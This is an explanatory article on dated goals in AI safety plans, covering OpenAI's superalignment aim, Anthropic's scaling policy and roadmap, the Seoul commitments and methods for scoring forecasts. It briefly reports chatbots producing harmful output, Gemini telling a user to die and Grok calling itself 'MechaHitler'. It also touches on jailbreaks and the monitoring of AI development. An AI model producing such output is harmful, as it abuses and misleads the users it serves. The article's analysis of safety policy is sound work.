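# Dated goals in AI safety plans and how they turned out

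## What a dated safety goal is and who has set them

A dated goal is a stated aim with a calendar date by which somebody is to reach it. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". Such goals have become common in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Companies, public research agencies and researchers working alone have set them, for tasks as large as OpenAI's and as small as an internal report.

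To judge in July 2027 whether OpenAI has met its goal, a reader has to know what alignment is, which of its challenges are core, whether OpenAI promised a solution or only aimed for one, and who decides whether the problem is solved. OpenAI partly answered the last question in a footnote, where it wrote that a solution includes evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. It named no panel, vote or test that would show whether the community was convinced.

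### The terms in these goals

Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people intend. Jan Leike led the OpenAI team with the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with the podcast host Filan (2023), he described alignment as fitting one AI system to one set of human values. He treated the choice of values as a separate question. By superintelligence he meant a system vastly smarter than humans, which might also think much faster and work with many copies of itself. In 2023, developers usually aligned a chatbot by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they preferred. Leike expected this to fail for superintelligence, because people cannot usefully rate work they do not understand.

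Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a modern AI model until it performs well, without engineers writing the rules it follows, and at first even the people who trained it do not know what the numbers do. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a small example of progress. When a user asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can trace how an internal pattern for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Anthropic's much larger dated goal is interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

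A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it could help with something catastrophic. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. A model that can do something dangerous may have no tendency to do it, and alignment research deals with such tendencies.

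A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and on the protections that follow. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company has to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it will stay below them, and state what it will do if a model crosses one, up to not developing or deploying the model at all. Three of the sixteen, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies before the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by the evaluation organisation METR.

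### Goals, commitments and forecasts

A goal is what somebody is trying to achieve. A commitment is a goal that somebody claims to be bound to meet. A forecast is what somebody expects to happen, whether or not they are doing anything about it. People often confuse the three, and this matters once the date arrives.

Amodei's April 2025 essay contains both the 2027 goal and a longer-range forecast. He writes that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. The goal's wording, "most model problems", may set a lower bar, but the natural reading is that Amodei set Anthropic a target well ahead of his own forecast. Missing the goal in 2027 would therefore not show that the forecast was wrong.

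OpenAI's announcement contained both a goal and a commitment. The four-year aim was a goal, since the company called it "incredibly ambitious" and wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". But OpenAI also committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem, without any such caveat, because a company decides how it uses its own computers. In his conversation with Filan, Leike added that the team was "accountable to that goal" and would have to tell the public if it fell short. That bound him to report the result, which is a much weaker commitment than achieving it. A fair account therefore has to judge the solution, the computing power and the reporting separately.

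Anthropic's policy requires it to keep a public list of dated aims, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, highlights Anthropic's statement that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company, which makes a miss embarrassing but not a breach. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that what Anthropic does call commitments hardly bind it either, so the two words no longer mark a difference. His complaint has some merit, since the Seoul promises are voluntary too. But the distinction still affects how to score a miss, because missing a goal, unlike breaking a commitment, may mean only that the company aimed too high, not that it went back on its word.

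### Deliverable goals and outcome goals

An author meets a deliverable goal by producing something, such as a report, a team or a prototype. An outcome goal is met only if a model, or the world, has a stated property. The archive in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) contains a convenient pair, both set on 19 February 2026:

- Deliverable: complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve the company's safeguards, by 1 April 2026.
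- Outcome: have an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) at least as good as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme put together, by 1 January 2027.

Anthropic was "highly confident" about the report but had only "moderate confidence" about the jailbreak method, because "this is a research problem and progress may be hard to predict". These are useful forecasts of whether it would meet its goals, but without percentages nobody can work out how many misses would show that the company had been overconfident.

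The difference in confidence makes sense. A team can control when it finishes a report by adding staff, cutting a chapter or stopping at a rougher draft, but it has no such control over whether a new method beats hundreds of outside participants. Estimating how long a goal will take also requires some idea of the steps, and for the hardest goals nobody has one. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that superintelligence alignment needed "new scientific and technical breakthroughs", which seem hard to schedule for a particular month.

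Outcome goals in AI safety also depend on work that the teams setting them do not direct. OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research and then hand the problem over to it. Leike told Filan that the project might take longer if general AI progress did not produce a capable enough model, and that the team might not have four years if progress was faster than expected.

Someone then has to establish that the outcome has been achieved, which can itself be a research problem. Leike worried less about badly aligned systems than about the possibility that "we don't actually really know how aligned they are". Gunning and Aha, who managed an American programme on explainable AI, faced a milder version of this problem. They concluded in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that measuring how explainable a model is takes experiments with human users, though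 it would be more convenient if a computer could score it. These experiments measure whether an explanation improves people's understanding, their performance and their judgement of when to trust the system. A realistic date for an outcome has to leave time for this kind of testing after the invention is finished.

Deliverables are easier to date and check than outcomes, but a finished deliverable may be little evidence of safety. The Seoul promise set a date for a deliverable, publishing a framework by the next summit. The governments presumably cared about keeping dangerous risks below the thresholds, but the text sets no date for that outcome. A company could meet the deadline with a thin document.

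### Who sets the dates, and why

Companies use dates partly to recruit. OpenAI's announcement was aimed partly at machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, and it links to the open positions. A four-year limit makes the work sound both urgent and possible. Leike told Filan that the team also chose four years because it wanted a solution early enough to be useful even if AI progressed very fast. So the date was based at least partly on when a solution would be needed, and not only on how long the work would take. Amodei did not explain why he chose 2027, but he may well have reasoned the same way, since he wrote in the same essay that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Dates chosen this way will tend to be early, however skilled the people who set them are.

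The other corporate motive is coordination inside the firm. Anthropic (2026) says in its roadmap that many of its goals need people to work together across departments and reporting lines, and that it hopes a public date will be a "forcing function" that pushes them to prioritise the task. According to the accompanying policy, this pressure matters because such safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Anthropic believes its earlier policy created similar pressure to work on its protections, but this is the company's own judgement, and it does not compare the result with what would have happened without the published policy.

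Rival companies set dates together at government summits. A firm that spends months on precautions may lose ground to competitors that do not, and Anthropic describes the danger that the developers with the weakest protections end up setting the pace. A shared deadline slightly reduces this risk. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, emphasized that companies from so many parts of the world were "all agreeing to the same commitments", in remarks quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The deadline was the next summit, to be held in France, a practical choice because ministers and the press would be there to ask which companies had delivered.

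Public research funders need dates because they have to account for the public money they spend. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, put the schedule into the terms of its explainable AI programme before any team had joined. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), presented at a briefing for prospective bidders in August 2016, outlines the funding call, with separate headings for milestones and deliverables. The programme began in May 2017 and had two phases, one of 18 months and one of 30. Its British counterpart, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), works similarly. In February 2024 it published the first version of its plan for Safeguarded AI (ARIA, 2024), a programme based on the idea of an AI "gatekeeper" that keeps other AI systems within limits set for a particular use. The Next Web (2024) reported that April that the agency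 would spend £59 million and intended to demonstrate a scalable proof of concept in one domain, perhaps balancing an electricity grid, by the programme's end.

Individual researchers have the least to gain from announcing a goal, but some post a plan for the coming year and return to it twelve months later. For those with no manager or contract milestones, this is mainly self-discipline, because a written plan makes it harder to forget what seemed important at the start of the year.

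### The goals in order of date

The table gives each goal as its owner first set it. It leaves out capability-indexed milestones, which fall due when AI systems reach a stated level of ability, and the yearly plans of individual researchers.

| Set | Owner | Goal | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 (programme start) | DARPA | Explainable models that let users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems | May 2021, after 48 months |
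| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI | Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 |
| By April 2024 | ARIA | Scalable proof of concept for Safeguarded AI in one domain | End of the programme |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies at the Seoul summit | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks | AI summit in France, February 2025 |
| April 2025 | Anthropic, through Amodei | Interpretability that reliably detects most model problems | 2027 |
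| 19 February 2026 | Anthropic | Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 |
| 19 February 2026 | Anthropic | Launch "moonshot" security research projects | 1 April 2026 |
| 19 February 2026 | Anthropic | Keep the public constitution for its Claude models current and assess the models against it | 1 October 2026 |
| 19 February 2026 | Anthropic | Jailbreak-finding method that matches the whole bug bounty | 1 January 2027 |
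| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | Inventory and cost analysis for working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | Prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of model weights | 30 September 2026 |
| By 19 October 2026 | Anthropic | Automated investigation of attacks that misuse its models | 1 January 2027 |
| By 19 October 2026 | Anthropic | Central records and AI monitoring of all critical internal AI development | 1 January 2027 |
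| By 19 October 2026 | Anthropic | A strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |
| 19 October 2026 | Anthropic | Policy proposal on evaluators embedded in AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| 19 October 2026 | Anthropic | Policy framework on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why there is none | 15 January 2027 |

More companies joined the Seoul commitments later, for a total of twenty signatories according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

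DARPA and OpenAI each allowed four years to achieve an outcome. Several of the 2026 goals allow about six to eight weeks, and most of those are to produce a document. Every 2026 entry comes from one company, which publishes a list of dated goals as a matter of policy, so the change does not show that the whole field has become more cautious. The table cannot show how other developers plan their safety work in private.

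### Who judges the result

The evidence on what became of these goals comes from sources that differ in how independent they are of the organizations that set them. DARPA appointed an independent government evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, before the first results were in. Anthropic grades its own roadmap. Its policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review checks only whether the company followed its main procedures, not what they achieved.

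Outsiders have counted the signatories of the Seoul promise that have published a framework. METR keeps one such index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and warns that inclusion is not an endorsement of a document's substance. Anyone can repeat such a count, but it doesn't show whether the frameworks are any good. Journalists can uncover facts that a company would rather keep private. For its report on OpenAI's pledge of computing power, Fortune (2024) relied on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, whose accounts an outsider can't check. Individual researchers mostly assess their own plans in public, where readers may or may not object. Statistics on late projects in other fields and experiments on how people respond to deadlines don't assess AI safety goals, but they give some idea of how often similar goals are met on time.

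## How to decide whether a dated goal was met

Two people can agree on every fact about a dated goal and still disagree about whether its owner met it. One may count a success that came three months late, or accept a narrower version of the goal that the owner adopted along the way. Settling the rules before the date would avoid most of these disputes. The most careful examples of such rules come from people who publish dated forecasts about AI rather than from companies with safety goals, but checking a forecast against events takes much the same work as checking a goal.

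### The procedure, step by step

The first step is to save the original wording, including footnotes and graphs, on the day the owner publishes it. *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows why the graphs matter. One of its measures was METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the real figure was rising at 1.04 times the pace implied by the group's forecasting model. But the curve on its published graph contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. Progress was therefore either roughly on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on which version counts as the original. The published graph, with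 a note about the error, seems the better choice because it is what readers saw.

The next step is to set the resolution criteria, meaning the test, the data and the judge that will decide whether the goal was met. The owner should do this when setting the goal, but an outsider can still do it later, as long as the date has not arrived. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a more precise version of that prediction so that it can be proved true or false. In *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), an outsider grades the forecasts in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and lists in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to tighten or loosen the standard later.

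The scorer then judges the inputs the owner promised, such as staff, money and computing power, separately from the results. For example, OpenAI's pledge of computing power and its four-year aim need separate verdicts.

Even careful criteria leave some unclear cases, so somebody also has to decide those. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote limited this to behaviour that users had not encouraged. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users' prompts and partly without prompting. The AI Futures Project found it unclear how far this counted against the prediction. Whoever made a prediction is badly placed to settle a case like that, so it is better to name somebody else before the date, as DARPA did when it appointed an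 outside evaluator.

The judge should then wait for the date before calling a forecast a miss, however poor its prospects look. *How Did Leopold Do?* (2026), another evaluation of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, called AI revenue his "clearest miss". He had predicted a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best so far was $60 billion. A reader objected that it was not yet April, and the evaluator agreed that the rating seemed harsh and changed the wording.

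The last step is to score the goal again some time after the date. In 2018 the State of AI Report, a yearly survey that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, but the State of AI Report (2026) still counts the prediction as a miss, because a forecast must count as wrong if it hasn't come true by its deadline. That is reasonable for a forecast but too strict for a safety goal, because a method of detecting dangerous behaviour may still be useful a year late. Its usefulness depends on whether the dangerous models arrived first, so the scorer should record the length of the delay.

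### The verdicts

Eight verdicts cover the possible cases.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met | The owner satisfied the original criteria by the original date |
| Met late | The owner satisfied the original criteria after the date |
| Partly met | By the date, the owner had satisfied some of the criteria but not all |
| Missed | The date has passed and the owner has not satisfied the criteria |
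| Restated | The owner changed the wording, scope or date before anybody scored the goal |
| Retired | The owner withdrew the goal without a finding that it was fully met |
| Not yet due | The date has not arrived |
| Untestable | The wording or the available evidence gives no way to decide |

Each verdict should be dated, because "missed" can become "met late" and an "untestable" verdict can change when new evidence comes out. "Restated" means only that the owner changed the goal, so a restated goal also needs a verdict on its original wording once the original date passes.

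The grade "partly met" is easy to abuse because the success rate depends on how partials are counted. The State of AI Report graded the ten predictions it made in 2025 as two hits, five partials and three misses. Its success rate is 20% if only full hits count, or 45% if each partial earns half a point. Over all 69 graded predictions since 2018, the gap is much smaller, 48% against 57%. A scorecard should therefore show the number of partials, so that readers can decide how much they should count.

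Goals that are not yet due don't belong in a success rate. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario and lists 27 (51%) as "confirmed", "ahead" or "on track", but only 14 (26%) are confirmed. "On track" is a sensible label for following progress, but it is a forecast that may turn out to be wrong.

### Missed or restated

An owner can avoid a likely miss by restating the goal. In a hypothetical list of ten goals due on 1 January, the owner postpones two in December until July, then meets six of the other eight. The owner's current page shows six of eight due goals met, or 75%, but measured against the original list the result is six of ten, or 60%. If the owner had kept the date but made the two postponed goals easy enough to reach, its page would show eight of ten, even though it might have done the same work in each case.

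Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin shows how much the result can depend on which version of a goal is used. The service started with 30 cars. In October 2025 the company's chief executive announced that it would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but in November he said that the fleet would double. The roboticist Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that doubling would mean 60 cars, and Brooks had no information that even this had happened. If Tesla had reached 60, it would have met its November goal but missed its October goal by 440 cars.

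Some changes to a goal are improvements. An owner may discover that its original test was bad, and counting every change as a failure would give it a reason to keep that test. A changed goal therefore needs two verdicts. "Restated, original missed" means that the owner changed the goal and did not do what it first said. Readers can then judge the reason for the change themselves.

### Scoring stated confidence

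When an owner attaches a probability to each goal, a scorer can check the owner's confidence as well as the results. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of goals, *p* is the probability the owner gave of meeting a goal, and *o* is 1 if the owner met it and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. An owner who gives every goal 50% scores 0.25 no matter how many they meet. The following five goals are invented.

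| Goal | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.79, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.158. This is well ahead of the 0.25 you would get by saying 50% for every goal, but it proves very little, because the score would have been 0.318, worse than that baseline, if goal B alone had failed.

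Luck can make a score based on five goals misleading. Suppose the owner's probabilities were exactly right and the goals were independent. There would still be a 19% chance that at least one of the two 90% goals failed, and the score would then always be worse than 0.25. Suppose instead that the owner was badly overconfident and every goal really had an even chance. There would be a 25% chance that both 90% goals succeeded, and the score would then always be better than 0.25. A company's goals often depend on the same staff and models, so they tend to fail together, which makes the score even less informative.

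The formula also needs a yes or no for each goal, and some goals don't have one. In *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026), a forecaster picked five fields and predicted for each an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. If the percentages are right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. But one of the ten predictions, about a mathematics journal, turned out to be more ambiguous than the forecaster had assumed. A goal that was partly met causes the same difficulty, so the scorer should decide beforehand whether that counts as 1, 0 or something in between.

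A low Brier score doesn't show that the goals were worth setting. An owner who sets only trivial goals, gives each a 99% chance of being met and meets them all will score close to zero.

### Brooks's yearly scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. He labelled each prediction NET (no earlier than a given year), BY (by a given year) or NIML (not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050). He has never edited the columns that hold the prediction, its date and his original comment. He writes updates in a separate column and colours each date to show whether it was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Readers can therefore check his verdict against the 2018 wording in the same row.

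In January 2025 Brooks added a further category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have happened but the technology that companies promised has not arrived. He had predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, but remote staff help its cars when they get stuck. During a power cut in the city on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars blocked junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo explained that some cars had sent requests for a human check before crossing, and that the spike in requests had caused a backlog.

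Brooks has a point about the remote staff, although his new category also lets him avoid grading himself "too pessimistic". His 2018 table entry for this prediction doesn't mention remote help, and he says the term "self-driving" implied at the time that there was none. Someone who had bet against him might well disagree. In other cases he is harder on himself than his wording requires. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and the share was only 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025. That is consistent with the prediction as worded, but he calls himself "way too optimistic".

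As this example shows, a NET prediction fails only if the event happens early, and it remains correct if the event never happens. Safety goals are all BY goals, so we can't use Brooks's record to estimate how often they should succeed, though his unedited table is a good model for recording them.

### AI 2027 and the pace ratio

The AI Futures Project used a different method for its scenario, estimating how fast each quantity was moving relative to its prediction. A ratio of 1 means on pace, and 0.5 means half as fast. If somebody predicts that a test score will rise from 40 to 80 within a year and it reaches 60 by then, the pace is 0.5, assuming a straight line. At that rate, the score will reach 80 a year late. A yes-or-no verdict would be "missed" whether the score reached 41, 60 or 79.

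The predictions in *AI 2027* varied a lot in how close they came to the real results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI was valued at that amount in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. If predictions are counted only as hits or misses at their dates, the first two are both misses, even though the second came true within months.

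The AI Futures Project put the pace for 2025 at roughly 65%, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. That is a fair reason, but the choice changes the figure by up to 26 percentage points, and it would be more convincing if the group had made it before seeing the data.

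A wrong estimate of the starting point can also make progress look slower than it was. One of the predictions was about uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to software research. After publishing the scenario, the group learned of a METR trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down, and it lowered its estimate of the uplift in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. The AI Futures Project told a reader that there had been significant progress during 2025, but that much of the apparent delay came from the corrected starting point.

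In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the overall pace upward, to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in what it counted, since it had removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had gone badly. It listed these changes openly, but the two figures are still not directly comparable. The August figure may not be the group's current view, because Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* discusses a November 2026 update in which the group moved towards shorter timelines.

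A pace ratio suits a safety goal only if the goal has a measurable quantity and a known starting value. It could suit Anthropic's aim of matching its bug bounty with an in-house jailbreak method, if somebody measured how the two compared at the outset. If the goal was to produce an internal report, the useful number is how many days late the report was.

### How scorecards go wrong

Vague words are the most common problem. *AI 2027* described models as "frequently updated", and the AI Futures Project graded this as correct. A reader commenting on the grading gave the prediction a B or B-minus, because he had taken "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week. Safety goals are full of similar words, such as "core", "reliably" and "most". Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, objected that claims about alignment are not graded as rigorously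 as benchmarks, because "'aligned' is a claim, not a measurement". A goal that uses such words can be scored only if it defines them with a number or a named test.

Anthropic grades its own roadmap, and most of these forecasters grade their own predictions, which is an obvious weakness. The State of AI Report's writers advise readers to be suspicious of their own "partial" grades. But people don't always grade their own forecasts most leniently. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader called the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and progress about a month behind. The scenario's own writers gave a less favorable verdict a few months later. An outside judge may be an admirer or a rival, so publishing the evidence for each verdict matters at least as much as having an independent judge.

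If an owner deletes the goals it has given up, survivorship bias makes its record look better than it was, and a new reader can't tell. Brooks avoids this in a table of twenty predictions about self-driving cars, most of them made by industry executives around 2017. He marks the predictions he knows were later retracted but keeps them in the table, so it doesn't understate how many confident dates failed. Eighteen of the twenty were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

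Finally, an owner can meet the measure without achieving its purpose. A detection method might catch most of the faults planted in a test and still overlook faults that nobody planted. The reverse may have happened with *AI 2027*, which predicted that AI would become more salient to the public. The survey that the AI Futures Project used to check this showed no progress, but the group believes that AI is much more salient than a year earlier and wonders whether it should have picked a better measure. It may be right, but owners will always be tempted to blame the measure when they miss. The scorer should keep the verdict on the chosen measure and record the doubt next to it.

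## Calendar dates or capability levels

A company can give a safety task a date, as Anthropic did with the jailbreak method it wants by 1 January 2027, or tie the task to a level of AI ability. A date is easy to plan around, but the dangerous models may arrive before it. Tying the task to ability avoids that problem, though nobody knows in advance when the work will be due.

### The margin

What matters for safety is which comes first, the capability or the safeguard, and by how much:

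$$\text{margin} = \text{date the capability arrives} - \text{date the safeguard is ready}$$

A positive margin means the safeguard came first. A team can have one even if it finishes three months late, and finishing on the promised day doesn't guarantee one.

To estimate the margin in advance, you need a forecast of when the capability will arrive. METR's time horizon is convenient for this because it has grown roughly exponentially. If a model released on date *t*₀ has a horizon of *H*₀, and horizons double every *d* days, they reach *H* on

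$$t = t_0 + d\,\log_2\frac{H}{H_0}$$

In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, at 60 minutes. *AI 2027* uses the 80% horizon instead. Suppose a safeguard has to exist before models reach a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its owner promises it for 1 January 2027. Getting from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, so whether that date is early enough depends on how long each doubling takes.

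| Doubling time | Models reach 16 hours | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2 June 2027 | +152 days |
| 4 months | 24 June 2026 | −191 days |
| 89 days | 15 February 2026 | −320 days |

The slowest pace, about seven months per doubling, is close to METR's long-run trend since 2019. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both estimated about four months, and METR measured 89 days for the period since 2024. The safeguard arrives in time only if a doubling takes more than 169 days. In February 2025, someone using the long-run trend would have expected to finish the safeguard five months early.

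METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and gave it a figure of "at least 16 hours". The margin is therefore minus nine or ten months, even if the team delivers on the promised day and deserves the verdict "met".

METR gives wide intervals around its estimates and regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. If the true horizon was only half as long, models would have needed one more doubling after March 2026, and even at 207 days per doubling they would have reached 16 hours by late October. METR also made a correction in March 2026 that lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months at these paces. Neither error is big enough to make the margin positive.

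The choice of threshold matters more. A time horizon measures the length of tasks, not danger, and 16 hours is only an example. If the safeguard was not needed until models reached 64 hours, the two extra doublings would take about six months at the fastest pace and almost fourteen at the slowest, so the margin could be positive or negative.

### The if-then design

Anthropic originally tied its safeguards to model capabilities because it could not tell when the risks would appear. Anthropic (2026) recalls that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model had a given capability, the company had to have a corresponding protection.

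In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the day. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it scored 50% on a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could replicate itself. Anthropic had to have security against theft in place before training such a model, and defences against misuse before deploying it.

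Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply". Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this pledge perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy. This was the part that protected the margin, because a developer that keeps such a pledge holds its models back until the safeguard is ready, so the safeguard can never be late. Without the pledge, reaching a threshold shows only that the safeguard is due.

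The policy set out what Anthropic would do when a test gave a warning. If the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If not, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the warning was a false alarm, Anthropic would design better tests and update the policy before continuing. If the warning was real, Anthropic would resume only after defining the next level and putting the security measures in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to it, and senior managers would consider deleting it.

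The design worked fairly well the first time it mattered. In 2023, Anthropic expected that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", and it activated the protections 20 months later, in May 2025. Anthropic reports that it developed better classifiers to comply, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

Anthropic had also changed some of its promises along the way. The changelog that Anthropic keeps in the policy records three changes that matter here:

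- In October 2024, version 2.0 dropped a fixed safety buffer between the tests and the dangerous level, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to show how large the buffer should be.
- In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped the promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels.
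- On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come through a jailbreak than through a stolen model.

These decisions may all have been sensible, but the last two came within two months of ASL-3 taking effect, and a scorer would have to record both promises as restated. Tying a promise to a capability level does not stop whoever made it from changing it as that capability approaches.

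### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the general pledge to pause with narrower conditions and a list of dated, non-binding goals.

Anthropic gives ambiguous thresholds as one reason. It had imagined that a model would clearly pass a dangerous level and that the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

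Another reason is that a company may not be able to provide the protections needed at higher levels on its own. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by then, but found that they had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

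The new policy still has capability thresholds, but most of the measures tied to them are now recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. In one, Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic has yet to match their protections. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and the current text says that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which is weaker than a pledge.

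### The dispute over version 3.0

GovAI worries that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted public scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends deployment anyway will not have the same effect. GovAI also fears that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports and roadmaps. It is still fairly positive about the change overall, partly because it never thought a pause was likely.

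Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is harsher, arguing that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who remembers Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Anthropic's defenders can point out that the pledge always had exceptions. Version 1.0 made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. Version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. But Mowshowitz observes that this exception covered following a careless rival past a threshold, whereas version 3.0 also allows Anthropic to cross first. He seems right that this was a substantial change and not just a clarification.

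In his later post on the details, thezvi adds the practical objection that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument for safety is strong enough. He also objects that the conditions for delay do not cover the situation he considers most likely, in which a strong competitor has worse protections and Anthropic has no significant lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change on its merits. He argues that companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments wisely, and that a target is most useful when it is ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak protections fit that description, but security against the best state attackers did not, and he does not think failing to achieve it should make Anthropic slow down. He also believes the old policy put pressure on risk assessment, because admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could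 have forced a very costly pause.

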